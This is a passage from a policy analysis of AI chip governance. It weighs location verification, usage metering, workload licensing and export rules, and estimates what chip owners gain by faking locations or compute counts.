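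But chips still matter as models become more efficient. A method that halves the computation needed to run a model lets people run it twice as much, whether they have one chip or a million. Chatham House itself accepts that export controls limit what Chinese companies can compute, and wants governments to add restrictions on large training runs, inference and cloud access. As for the danger from small users, Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share facing cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a strong Anthropic model. Three months of polling can't rule out a rare, severe attack, but it is some evidence against a widespread surge in attacks.

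The three positions partly concern different opponents. In a contest between states or leading companies, the position that total computing power matters most has the best evidence at the end of 2026, because research and inference now use most of the chips. The largest training runs still matter for anyone trying to reach the frontier first. The third position is close to right for criminals and small groups, and governance functions on data-centre chips can do little about these groups.

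Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly proposes tracking how a developer allocates all its computing, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. It is easier to verify how many chips a developer has than what the chips are doing, which favours functions that don't have to identify the job.

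### Which functions stand in the way of which uses

Location verification can reveal that 10,000 chips are in a forbidden country, whether they are training a model or analyzing camera footage, but it doesn't help when a permitted owner uses chips for harm in a permitted place.

A general licence to operate a chip covers every use, including inference. Licences for particular jobs are narrower, but enforcing them requires identifying which job the chip is running. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only with cooperative cloud providers. Nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work. Distinguishing fine-tuning for medical research from fine-tuning for weapons research would be even harder, because the arithmetic can be identical.

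A meter is most useful for large jobs. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations is hard to explain away, while a fine-tuning job of 10^22 is less than a ten-thousandth of what the example fleet can do in a year. Operations are also a poor measure of how many agents a fleet can run, because that also depends on memory and the links between chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so a regulator who tracked only operations would have missed much of the growth.

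A cluster-size limit of 1,000 chips would obstruct a frontier training run and slow the largest reinforcement learning jobs, but someone with 10,000 chips could still run ten groups of agents or ten sets of experiments at once. The limit would have to fall to a few dozen chips or fewer to interfere with running a strong model, which would also hamper many lawful customers.

The entries in the table assume that each function works as intended.

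| Use | Location verification | Usage metering | Workload licensing | Cluster-size limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Reveals chips in forbidden places | Reveals a large undeclared run if all the chips report | Blocks without a valid licence | Blocks or greatly slows |
| Running many copies, including for AI research | Reveals chips in forbidden places | Reveals heavy use, but not its purpose | Blocks if the licence covers inference | Little effect unless the cap is very low |
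| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Reveals chips in forbidden places | Reveals large jobs and misses small ones | Blocks if the licence covers all training | Slows only the largest jobs |
| Military or surveillance use | Reveals chips in forbidden places, but not military use in permitted ones | Little effect, because it doesn't show the purpose | Blocks if the issuer refuses that owner a licence | Little effect |
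| Small-scale misuse | Little effect | Little effect | Blocks on unlicensed AI chips, but not on personal computers | No effect |

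## Location verification: what a false location is worth

A diverted chip computes at full speed wherever it is, so faking its location only helps the owner avoid detection and the consequences. How much that is worth depends on how the government responds to a failed check and on what the owner could have done with the chips lawfully. A US rule of November 2026 changed the lawful options.

### How ping-based verification works

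The landmark scheme is also called ping-based verification. Each check has four steps:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature. Because the number is new, the owner can't have prepared the reply in advance.
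4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be away.

If t is the round-trip time and s the speed of the signal, the distance d obeys

d ≤ s × t / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 150 kilometres of distance. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 100 kilometres.

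A server in Singapore can show that a chip is not in China by timing how quickly the chip replies to a message. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, or 20 through fibre. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres and can't be in China. The method is much weaker close to a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within a millisecond to rule China out, and ordinary network delays could use up most of that.

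A chip's reply to a server can't travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves almost nothing, since the chip may be far away, the network may be congested, or the owner may have delayed the reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore distinguishes finding a chip that could be anywhere, which is hard and still needs research, from showing that a chip is outside a restricted country, which is easier. IAPS thought the second capability was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

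The precision ranges from about 10 to 1,000 kilometres. A verifier can narrow the area by assuming that signals travel at typical internet speeds, which are well below the speed of light. But then a chip whose owner has unusually fast connections would seem closer to the server than it is. The limit of 150 kilometres per millisecond avoids this weakness but leaves a larger area where the chip could be.

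GPS is far more precise, to within 3 to 100 metres, but IAPS notes that equipment to fake GPS signals costs about $200 and that real signals may not reach chips inside a data centre. IAPS estimated that a software-based ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That looks low for a system that has to cover the world and withstand owners who want to fake their chips' locations.

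An owner who copied a chip's signing key could use another device to answer pings meant for that chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU instead by its hardware fingerprint, the small physical differences between it and other chips of the same model. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

That is promising, but small tests can't show how rare lookalikes are. If the method confused one pair of chips in 10,000, a test on 50 chips would probably miss the problem because it compares only 1,225 pairs, yet each chip in a register of a million would have about 100 lookalikes. Fingerprints may also drift as chips age or heat up, and the verifier still needs assurance that the measurement came from the chip that answered the ping.

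### What an approved location leaves out

If a chip in Singapore answers every ping within 2 milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometres of the server, but the person giving it work could be in Beijing. More precise timing would not reveal who that customer is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection, pointing out that a GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. NVIDIA's tool already runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, which weakens the article's other claim that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale.

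Chips also have to be switched on and connected to respond to a location check. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that ping-based checks reveal little during shipping and warehousing. Smugglers do much of their work in those stages, so the first sign of a diversion may be that a chip never responds. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, or it may be broken or still in its box. Unless regulators follow up when chips don't respond, an owner has no reason to fake a location.

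### The gain on the example fleet

Suppose the 10,000 chips of the example fleet are already in a forbidden country and would earn $175.2 million over the year. With location verification working, assume a 30% chance that detection costs the owner the use of the chips from the start of the year. The owner can then expect 70% of the full value, or $122.6 million. A convincing false location removes the risk:

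G = $175.2 million − $122.6 million = $52.6 million

That is about $53 million, or $5,256 per chip. The gain rises in proportion to the number of chips, whatever the owner uses them for.

The 30% is an assumption, and it combines several chances. Suppose a diverted chip has a 90% chance of failing the check, the regulator follows up half of all failures, and two-thirds of the follow-ups end with the owner losing the chips:

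0.9 × 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.30

If the regulator could follow up on every failure, the chance would double to 60% and the gain would double to $105 million. Better enforcement makes a false location more valuable, so a government that hires more investigators may also need better-protected chips.

Follow-up is probably the weakest step now. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar. The administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects that this would still not fully close the gap.

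If a failed check also switches the chip off, a diverted chip is worthless without a false location, so an attacker who can fake the location gains the fleet's full $175.2 million.

| Consequence of a failed check | Gain for the fleet | Gain per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing the chips | $17.5 million | $1,752 |
| 30% chance | $52.6 million | $5,256 |
| 60% chance | $105.1 million | $10,512 |
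| The chip switches off | $175.2 million | $17,520 |

If failing the location check switched chips off, an attacker would gain more than three times as much from a false location as in the 30% case, so the same check would need much better protection. Honest owners' chips would also stop whenever a network fault delayed a reply.

The $53 million estimate could be too high. If the authorities have a 10% chance of finding the chips through informants or shipping records whatever the pings show, a false location removes only 20 percentage points of risk and is worth $35 million. If the owner would on average lose the chips halfway through the year, the $53 million falls to $26 million. The estimate could also be too low, because an owner who loses chips at the start of a three-year working life loses all three years of use. At a constant price, avoiding a 30% chance of that loss is worth $158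 million.

The chance of losing the chips also depends on where they are. American officials can get chips seized in a cooperative country, but they can't send an inspector into a Chinese data centre whose owner refuses. A 30% chance of loss seems too high for chips that are already there and keep running after a failed check. The user would mainly worry about future deliveries, and the smugglers would face the most risk.

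AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. At that rate, the route would handle $600 million of chips a year. If the smugglers kept a tenth of that (an assumed margin), they would make $60 million a year, and a 30% chance of losing the route would reduce their expected annual income by $18 million. Falsifying the location of chips they had already delivered would also protect that income.

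### How many chips smugglers divert

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is 45 times as many chips as in the example fleet, with as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips could do $7.9 billion worth of computing a year.

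The estimate of how many chips are smuggled is very uncertain. American indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have used such reports to build statistical models of the total. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, told Tavenner that the result depends heavily on how much smuggling stays hidden. Suppose investigators knew of 50,000 smuggled chips (an invented figure). The total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggling were hidden and 500,000 if 90% were.

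The trade in restricted chips uses several routes, so closing one may only move it to another. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three ways restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach Chinese users. It covers purchases by universities, shipment through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

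Most of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 had no location function to defeat, but the estimate gives an indication of future demand, which matters a great deal to the value of a reusable break. If someone could supply false locations for a tenth as many chips, the owners would gain up to $237 million a year under the 30% assumption. IAPS expected that pings combined with a central chip register would make large-scale faking impractical for most attackers other than states. That may not hold if attackers can share the cost.

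### CSET's comparison of methods

Pings are only one way to check where chips are. *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections of chips that owners mail in, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. It divides geolocation into GPS, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

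The study judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four.

To choose between pings and physical inspections, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings were expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

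That is strong support for the ranking, because it doesn't depend on picking the right scenario out of the 10 million. But the ranking doesn't show how much smuggling either method would stop, since a method that finds more chips per dollar could still find few chips. Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations" and that the amount of smuggling location checks would deter is "unknowable". Feldgoise also said that enforcement can't prevent all smuggling but can realistically aim to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings.

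CSET treats physical inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on what pings reveal. Avellar similarly proposes using pings first, then a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. A false location would be worth more under this arrangement than under inspections alone, because a chip that passes its pings is less likely to get a visit. Inspecting a few chips at random, including ones with perfect records, would reduce that advantage.

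### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a voluntary product into a condition of export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Secretary of Commerce up to one year after enactment to issue a mandatory requirement that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and rely on techniques that are feasible on the day the law is enacted.

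The Chip Security Act leaves room for mechanisms other than a ping. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which also accepts physical measures such as periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because owners who know the date can move the evidence. The objection is sound, because someone whose chips face only scheduled audits doesn't need to fake a location between visits, whereas a server can ping a chip at any time.

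Exporters would also have to notify the Commerce Department when a chip turns up somewhere other than the location on its licence application, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a supportive explainer from the Foundation for American Innovation. This duty would not stop the chip from working.

The bill also says that it does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, concludes that the law "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the quoted clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring a kill switch, and doesn't stop a manufacturer from building one. If manufacturers do no more than the Act requires, the gain from a false location stays in the upper rows of the table.

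The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA and AMD, strongly opposes the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 news story, reports that the association objects to a rush to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" that could undermine trust in American chips abroad. Other companies signed a letter supporting the bill, including the geolocation firm GeoComply, which may hope to sell location checks.

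NVIDIA seems to have been less doubtful in private. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, the company told Representative Bill Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. Its decision to require neoclouds abroad to use its own tool also suggests this. This answers the objection that location checks are infeasible, but it is still fair to call them "unproven" if that means untested against owners who are trying to cheat. The worry about foreign buyers' trust is harder to assess, since they may dislike any chip that reports to Washington, however little it reports.

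The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. In July 2026, it was due to enter the Senate's version of the annual defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The final text was expected within days.

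The Chip Security Act's wording could still matter a great deal. Faisal describes the bill as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, and CSET found inventory tools insufficiently secure. If the Commerce Department accepts them, a smuggler may be able to falsify an inventory record instead of a location ping. An amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered in June would have the department first assess possible mechanisms and develop incentives for companies to adopt them, so the choice of mechanism may come only after the bill passes.

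### What the November 2026 rule changes

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often legally rent advanced American chips in third-country data centres, even though nobody could ship those chips to China without a licence. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, since 2009, BIS had not considered providing computing power through the cloud to be an export. Whether BIS allowed an arrangement therefore depended mostly on whether the chips were in an approved location.

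The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers later changes, such as a data centre taking on Chinese customers after its chips arrive.

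"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed that American export rules use. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The threshold is therefore about 760 such chips:

12 million ÷ (790 million ÷ 50,000) ≈ 760

The example fleet is about 13 times the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by splitting a cluster across linked buildings. But 760 chips are enough for a lot of fine-tuning, and access below the threshold needs no licence under this part of the rule.

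The rule affects what a false location is worth by changing what the owner could earn lawfully. Suppose the fleet is in Malaysia, where lawful customers pay $2 per chip-hour, and a buyer in China would pay $2.30 to have the chips there. Without a false location, diverting the chips would carry the same 30% risk of losing them and bring in an expected $1.61 per chip-hour, so the owner would keep them in Malaysia. A false location is then worth only the extra 30 cents per chip-hour, or $26 million over the year.

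Now suppose that Chinese companies, having lost their access to rented chips abroad, raise their offer to $3. Even with the check working, diverted chips would bring in an expected $2.10, so the owner sends them to China anyway. A false location saves the 30% of $3 that the owner would expect to lose to detection, or 90 cents per chip-hour and $79 million a year. The prices are invented, but closing the lawful route clearly makes smuggling more profitable and a false location more valuable, three times as valuable in this example.

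The AI Overwatch Act could make a false location even more valuable. Faisal reports that it would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months and would also target remote access.

At the same time, an approved location is worth less as evidence. If the Malaysian fleet secretly serves a Chinese developer, every chip passes every ping and the owner doesn't need to fake a location. The deception is in the customer records, where tamper resistance in the chip can't help. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the restricted countries.

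The rule also changes which locations count as approved. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, with an exception for qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. According to Johnson, the Commerce Secretary judged that these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. A licence for a site in Singapore doesn't cover one across a narrow strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. A method accurate to 10 kilometres at best often can't distinguish the two sites.

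Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's start, to obtain a licence. Some may prefer to hide who the customer is. Avellar recommends stricter identity checks on buyers, including automated searches of company filings for hidden owners, but notes that these checks work before a sale and can't serve as continuous monitoring. Location pings can be repeated every hour for as long as the chip runs, but they can't detect a change of customer.

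## Usage metering: what a false count is worth

A usage meter can show how much work an owner does with a chip, which the chip's location doesn't reveal. This works only if the count is true and somebody compares it with what the owner declared.

### Counting operations on one chip

The cheapest meter would use the performance counters that chips already have. At the end of each month, say, the chip would sign its running total with its secret key, and the verifier would subtract the previous month's total. O'Gara and colleagues propose sharing the matching public key before the first measurement, so the owner couldn't swap in another device's key afterwards.

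These counters are poorly protected against a hostile owner, so Ansari suggests using them for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and using a separate guarantee processor for international agreements.

A guarantee processor is a small extra processor that measures what the AI chip does and signs the result. In *Part II* of a series on such hardware, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour placing it where all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through it, for example in the network card, inside an enclosure that guards against tampering. A third party could make the card, publish its design for inspection and fit it to existing servers. The processor could estimate operations from the chip's counters, the code sent to the chip and its power use, and an attacker would have to falsify all three consistently. It could also repeat a small random share of the calculations to check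 that the chip did the work it was given. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much routing all traffic through such a processor would slow the chip.

### Combining counts without counting twice

Legal thresholds apply to a model, and thousands of chips may contribute to one model. If each chip passes on a running total, the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

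Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for every chip:

1. The owner switches each chip off and on to clear its memory. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of every chip whose work could have influenced that data, with a count for each.
3. The receiving processor copies any new chips into its own log. For chips already there, it keeps the higher count.
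4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a signed certificate goes with it. The total is the sum of the entries in the log.

In the example, A's log now has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the right answer. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

This method can still miss work whose results never leave a chip, such as failed attempts at a problem when a developer trains only on the successful ones. An owner could also take a partly trained model out of the cluster, bring it back disguised as ordinary data and start a supposedly new run with the count at zero. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor to explain any large amount of outside data or a long delay before the chips can use it. If each run had to stop at 10^26 operations and outside data had to wait three months, a developer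 who wanted 10^27 would need ten runs and nine waits. The waits alone would take 27 months, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

### What a verifier does with the count

A total count of operations is of little use until the verifier knows what the operations were for. An owner could claim that 80% of a data centre serves customers and 20% trains models when the whole site is training one model, and the total would be the same in both cases.

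*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes the remedy as compute accounting. The verifier measures how much computing the chips did, then checks the jobs the owner has declared and whether they account for nearly all of the total. The verifier can check jobs by rerunning parts of them on computers that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the goal as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

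That is a demanding standard for the example fleet. At 50% utilisation, which good training runs commonly reach, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. The fleet has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so the verifier would have to account for about 94% of them to rule out a single run of that size. For an owner with 100,000 chips, the figure rises to 99.4%. Honest owners may struggle to document their work that completely, because engineers run many small tests and jobs crash.

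The owner can also hide forbidden work when every meter reads correctly. During training, it is often quicker to recalculate an intermediate result than to fetch it from memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model's mathematics requires. An owner who overstates this recalculation can pass off forbidden work as part of it. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier cap the ratio of operations performed to operations required, although a strict cap would make honest training less efficient.

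### The gain on the example fleet

A false count has value only if a rule depends on the number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but another order revoked it in January 2025. CNAS (2026) noted in June that American cloud providers still have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they know with the government.

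The AI Act's threshold adds obligations to a training run but doesn't forbid it. If those obligations cost a developer $5 million (an assumed figure), a false count is worth at most $5 million, however valuable the model. The developer would also have to trust everyone who knows the run's true size, and Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people.

A limit on total use makes the meter more valuable to an attacker. Suppose a rule allows the example fleet 65.7 million chip-hours a year, three-quarters of what it can supply. An owner who runs it constantly has to hide the other quarter:

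21.9 million chip-hours × $2 = $43.8 million

That is about $44 million, assuming the chips would otherwise be idle for those hours and the penalty for admitting the excess is at least as large.

The same hidden quarter could be worth far more under a treaty. At 40% utilisation, 2,500 chips perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, enough for three training runs at the EU's threshold of 10^25. If a treaty held everyone else to that threshold, a government that secretly trained a model with three times as much compute would have something its rivals couldn't buy. That might be worth $2 billion, though nobody can estimate the value well.

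It is unclear how strict such a treaty might be. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the institute's proposal. MIRI, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and let a coalition of states monitor it. The example fleet has 625 times that much computing power.

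Hiding a dangerous project also gets easier over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, and more actors have a reason to try. If better methods meant a model needed a third as much computing, the government in the example would have to hide the work of only about 830 chips.

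### Why hiding a lot means altering many chips

A chip that works all year on forbidden jobs and reports none of it hides 8,760 chip-hours. The owner of the example fleet therefore has to falsify the readings of at least 2,500 chips to hide a quarter of its work, and a random inspection is quite likely to include one of them. If a share h of the chips misreport and inspectors check k chips at random, the chance of catching at least one is

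1 − (1 − h)^k

With h at 25% and k at 10, the chance is 94%. With h at 1%, it is only 10%.

| Share of chips misreporting | Chips altered | Most work hidden in a year | Chance that 10 checks catch one | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,500 | $43.8 million | 94% | 8 |
| 10% | 1,000 | $17.5 million | 65% | 22 |
| 1% | 100 | $1.75 million | 10% | About 230 |

An owner who expects to gain $44 million from cheating and would lose $100 million if caught should be deterred once the chance of detection passes 44%. When a quarter of the chips misreport, three checks have a 58% chance of catching at least one. Small-scale cheating is much harder to catch, but also worth much less. Inspectors can improve their odds by coming back, provided that the signs of alteration last. If 1% of the chips misreport, ten checks a month have a 70% chance of catching at least one within a year.

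All these figures assume that an inspector always recognises an altered chip. If inspectors miss half of the altered chips they check, ten checks have a 74% chance of exposing an owner who has altered a quarter of the fleet. If the attacker exploits a software flaw that leaves no trace, inspecting the chips won't reveal it, even if every meter in the fleet is wrong. Random checks are therefore a good defence against breaks that must be repeated on each chip, but may be useless against one that can be reused across the fleet.

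*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of sampling chips in this way. Shavit designed it to catch rule-breakers who try to avoid detection. Firmware saves a fingerprint of part of the model in a chip's memory at random moments. The owner keeps records of each training run, and inspectors check that the records would have produced the fingerprints. They also look for physical damage, because Shavit expected most hardware attacks to leave marks that are nearly impossible to hide. A register of chips prevents the owner from keeping some out of the sample.

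Shavit's formula replaces h in the formula above with the share of chips the run needs, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved a fingerprint during the period. If a chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, that chance is 95%. Ten checks would then catch a run on a quarter of the chips 93% of the time, compared with 94% under the formula above. Shavit's formula also allows for runs that last longer than one inspection period.

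Shavit calculated that an owner of 100,000 H100s would need 771 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations. Catching a run about the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10^23 operations, would take 24,300 because it uses far fewer of the chips. Shavit estimated that policing runs of 10^25 operations worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The assumed stock is about twice what Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, so the estimate of inspections is not yet too low. But the scheme requires governments to open all their data centres to a common inspectorate. If inspectors visit only some owners, several owners can each lend a few chips to a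 shared run.

Later researchers have kept the sampling but relied less on the chip. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor take the fingerprints, and warn that checking the records by hand could take skilled engineers a long time. Baker and colleagues list on-chip records as one of six ways to verify an agreement, alongside devices attached to the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. In April 2026, Ansari listed Shavit's scheme among ideas that still need research and development.

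### Checking the count against power use

Computing takes electricity, and an owner can't falsify an outside power meter by changing the chip. Suppose each chip in the example fleet draws 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle. If 2,500 chips report that they are idle, the fleet should draw 5.5 megawatts. If those chips are actually busy, it will draw 7 megawatts, 27% more than expected. An ordinary electricity meter could reveal the difference once the verifier had subtracted the power used for cooling.

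The owner can make hidden work harder to notice by under-reporting a little on every chip, but then every chip is altered and a random check of any one could expose the fraud. Power checks and random inspections therefore work well together, because what helps an attacker evade one increases the risk of being caught by the other.

A cleverer owner would report that the 2,500 chips are busy with something allowed. Power use then matches the report, and the verifier has to work out what the chips did from how much electricity they used. Baker and colleagues give the basic calculation:

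operations = power × time × operations per unit of energy

The last term changes with the precision of the numbers, the amount of data the chip moves, its clock speed and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. A chip's utilisation can vary far more between jobs, from under 1% to around 90%.

A verifier may therefore know only that a chip performed either some amount of job A or a different amount of job B. Suppose that, for the same electricity, one server can perform 100 operations of A or 200 of B, while a second can perform 200 of A or 100 of B. An owner who runs B on the first and A on the second performs 400 operations. The owner can claim to have run A on the first and B on the second, which would total only 200 operations and match the same power readings. Baker and colleagues would counter this by rejecting declarations that assign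 jobs to servers so inefficiently.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could identify what chips are doing if a state wanted to deceive the verifier. Ansari found no published study of how often such methods mistake other heavy computing for AI training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Tajdari, 2026) begins to test detection against deliberate evasion, in five rounds of attack and improvement. Its method uses signals from NVIDIA's monitoring software and doesn't read the model or the training data. The method is promising for catching a cloud customer, but the owner of the machines is harder to catch because they can interfere with the software.

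### Getting under a threshold with a true count

An attacker doesn't need to defeat a meter if accurate readings can stay below the threshold. One method is to split a run into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a RAND example in which a developer divides the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, into 58 parts of 10^22 operations. The whole run is about 6 × 10^23 operations, far below the EU's threshold, so splitting it would matter only under a much lower one. But the method works at any scale if the threshold applies to each job separately.

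Splitting is lawful only under such a rule. The AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used to train a model, so a developer who trains it in pieces still has to add them up. A dishonest developer can leave pieces out and hope that nobody else adds them up. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect most splitting if they identified their customers and pooled records of large jobs. They consider the rule effective even if a developer can escape notice by taking three years to train a model, because the model will be obsolete by then.

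*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) adds that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is just above current models, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers, and Seferis and Fist think fewer than ten can handle frontier training at all. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the EU's threshold, so a developer can train a useful model far below the frontier without using many providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also warns that jobs running in parallel at different providers can be hard to link to each other. The groups of chips that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the gaps to disguise the pattern. None of these arguments covers a developer that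 uses only its own chips.

Other methods reduce the computing needed to train a model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate the effect of four of them and propose a way to account for each.

| Method | Effect | Proposed accounting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | About 2% better performance for 14.4% more computing | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
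| Distillation and other reuse of a model | Up to about 10 times less training | Allow for the saving when calculating the total |
| Expanding a smaller trained model | 20% to 76% less training | Allow for the saving when calculating the total |
| Using more inference | About 100 times less training for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Take inference into account |

Distillation is probably the most attractive option. If it takes 10^25 operations to produce a model that would otherwise need 10^26, the developer saves about $126 million at $2 per chip-hour and no longer has to lie about the count. Using more inference suits a government that wants good answers to a few hard questions. If an answer normally costs one cent, 100 to 1,000 times more inference raises that to between $1 and $10, which a weapons laboratory could easily afford but the operator of a free chatbot could not. Fine-tuning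 improves a model's general ability much less, though it can help a lot with a narrow task.

These substitutes reduce the gain from attacking the meter. If the owner could earn $1.80 per chip-hour by using the hidden quarter of the fleet for lawful distillation, instead of $2 on a forbidden run, falsifying the count is worth only $4.4 million instead of $44 million, and few owners would alter 2,500 chips for that. If the rule limits total use, distillation lets the owner do more within the limit but doesn't raise it, so an owner who wants more computing than the rule permits still has reason to attack the meter.

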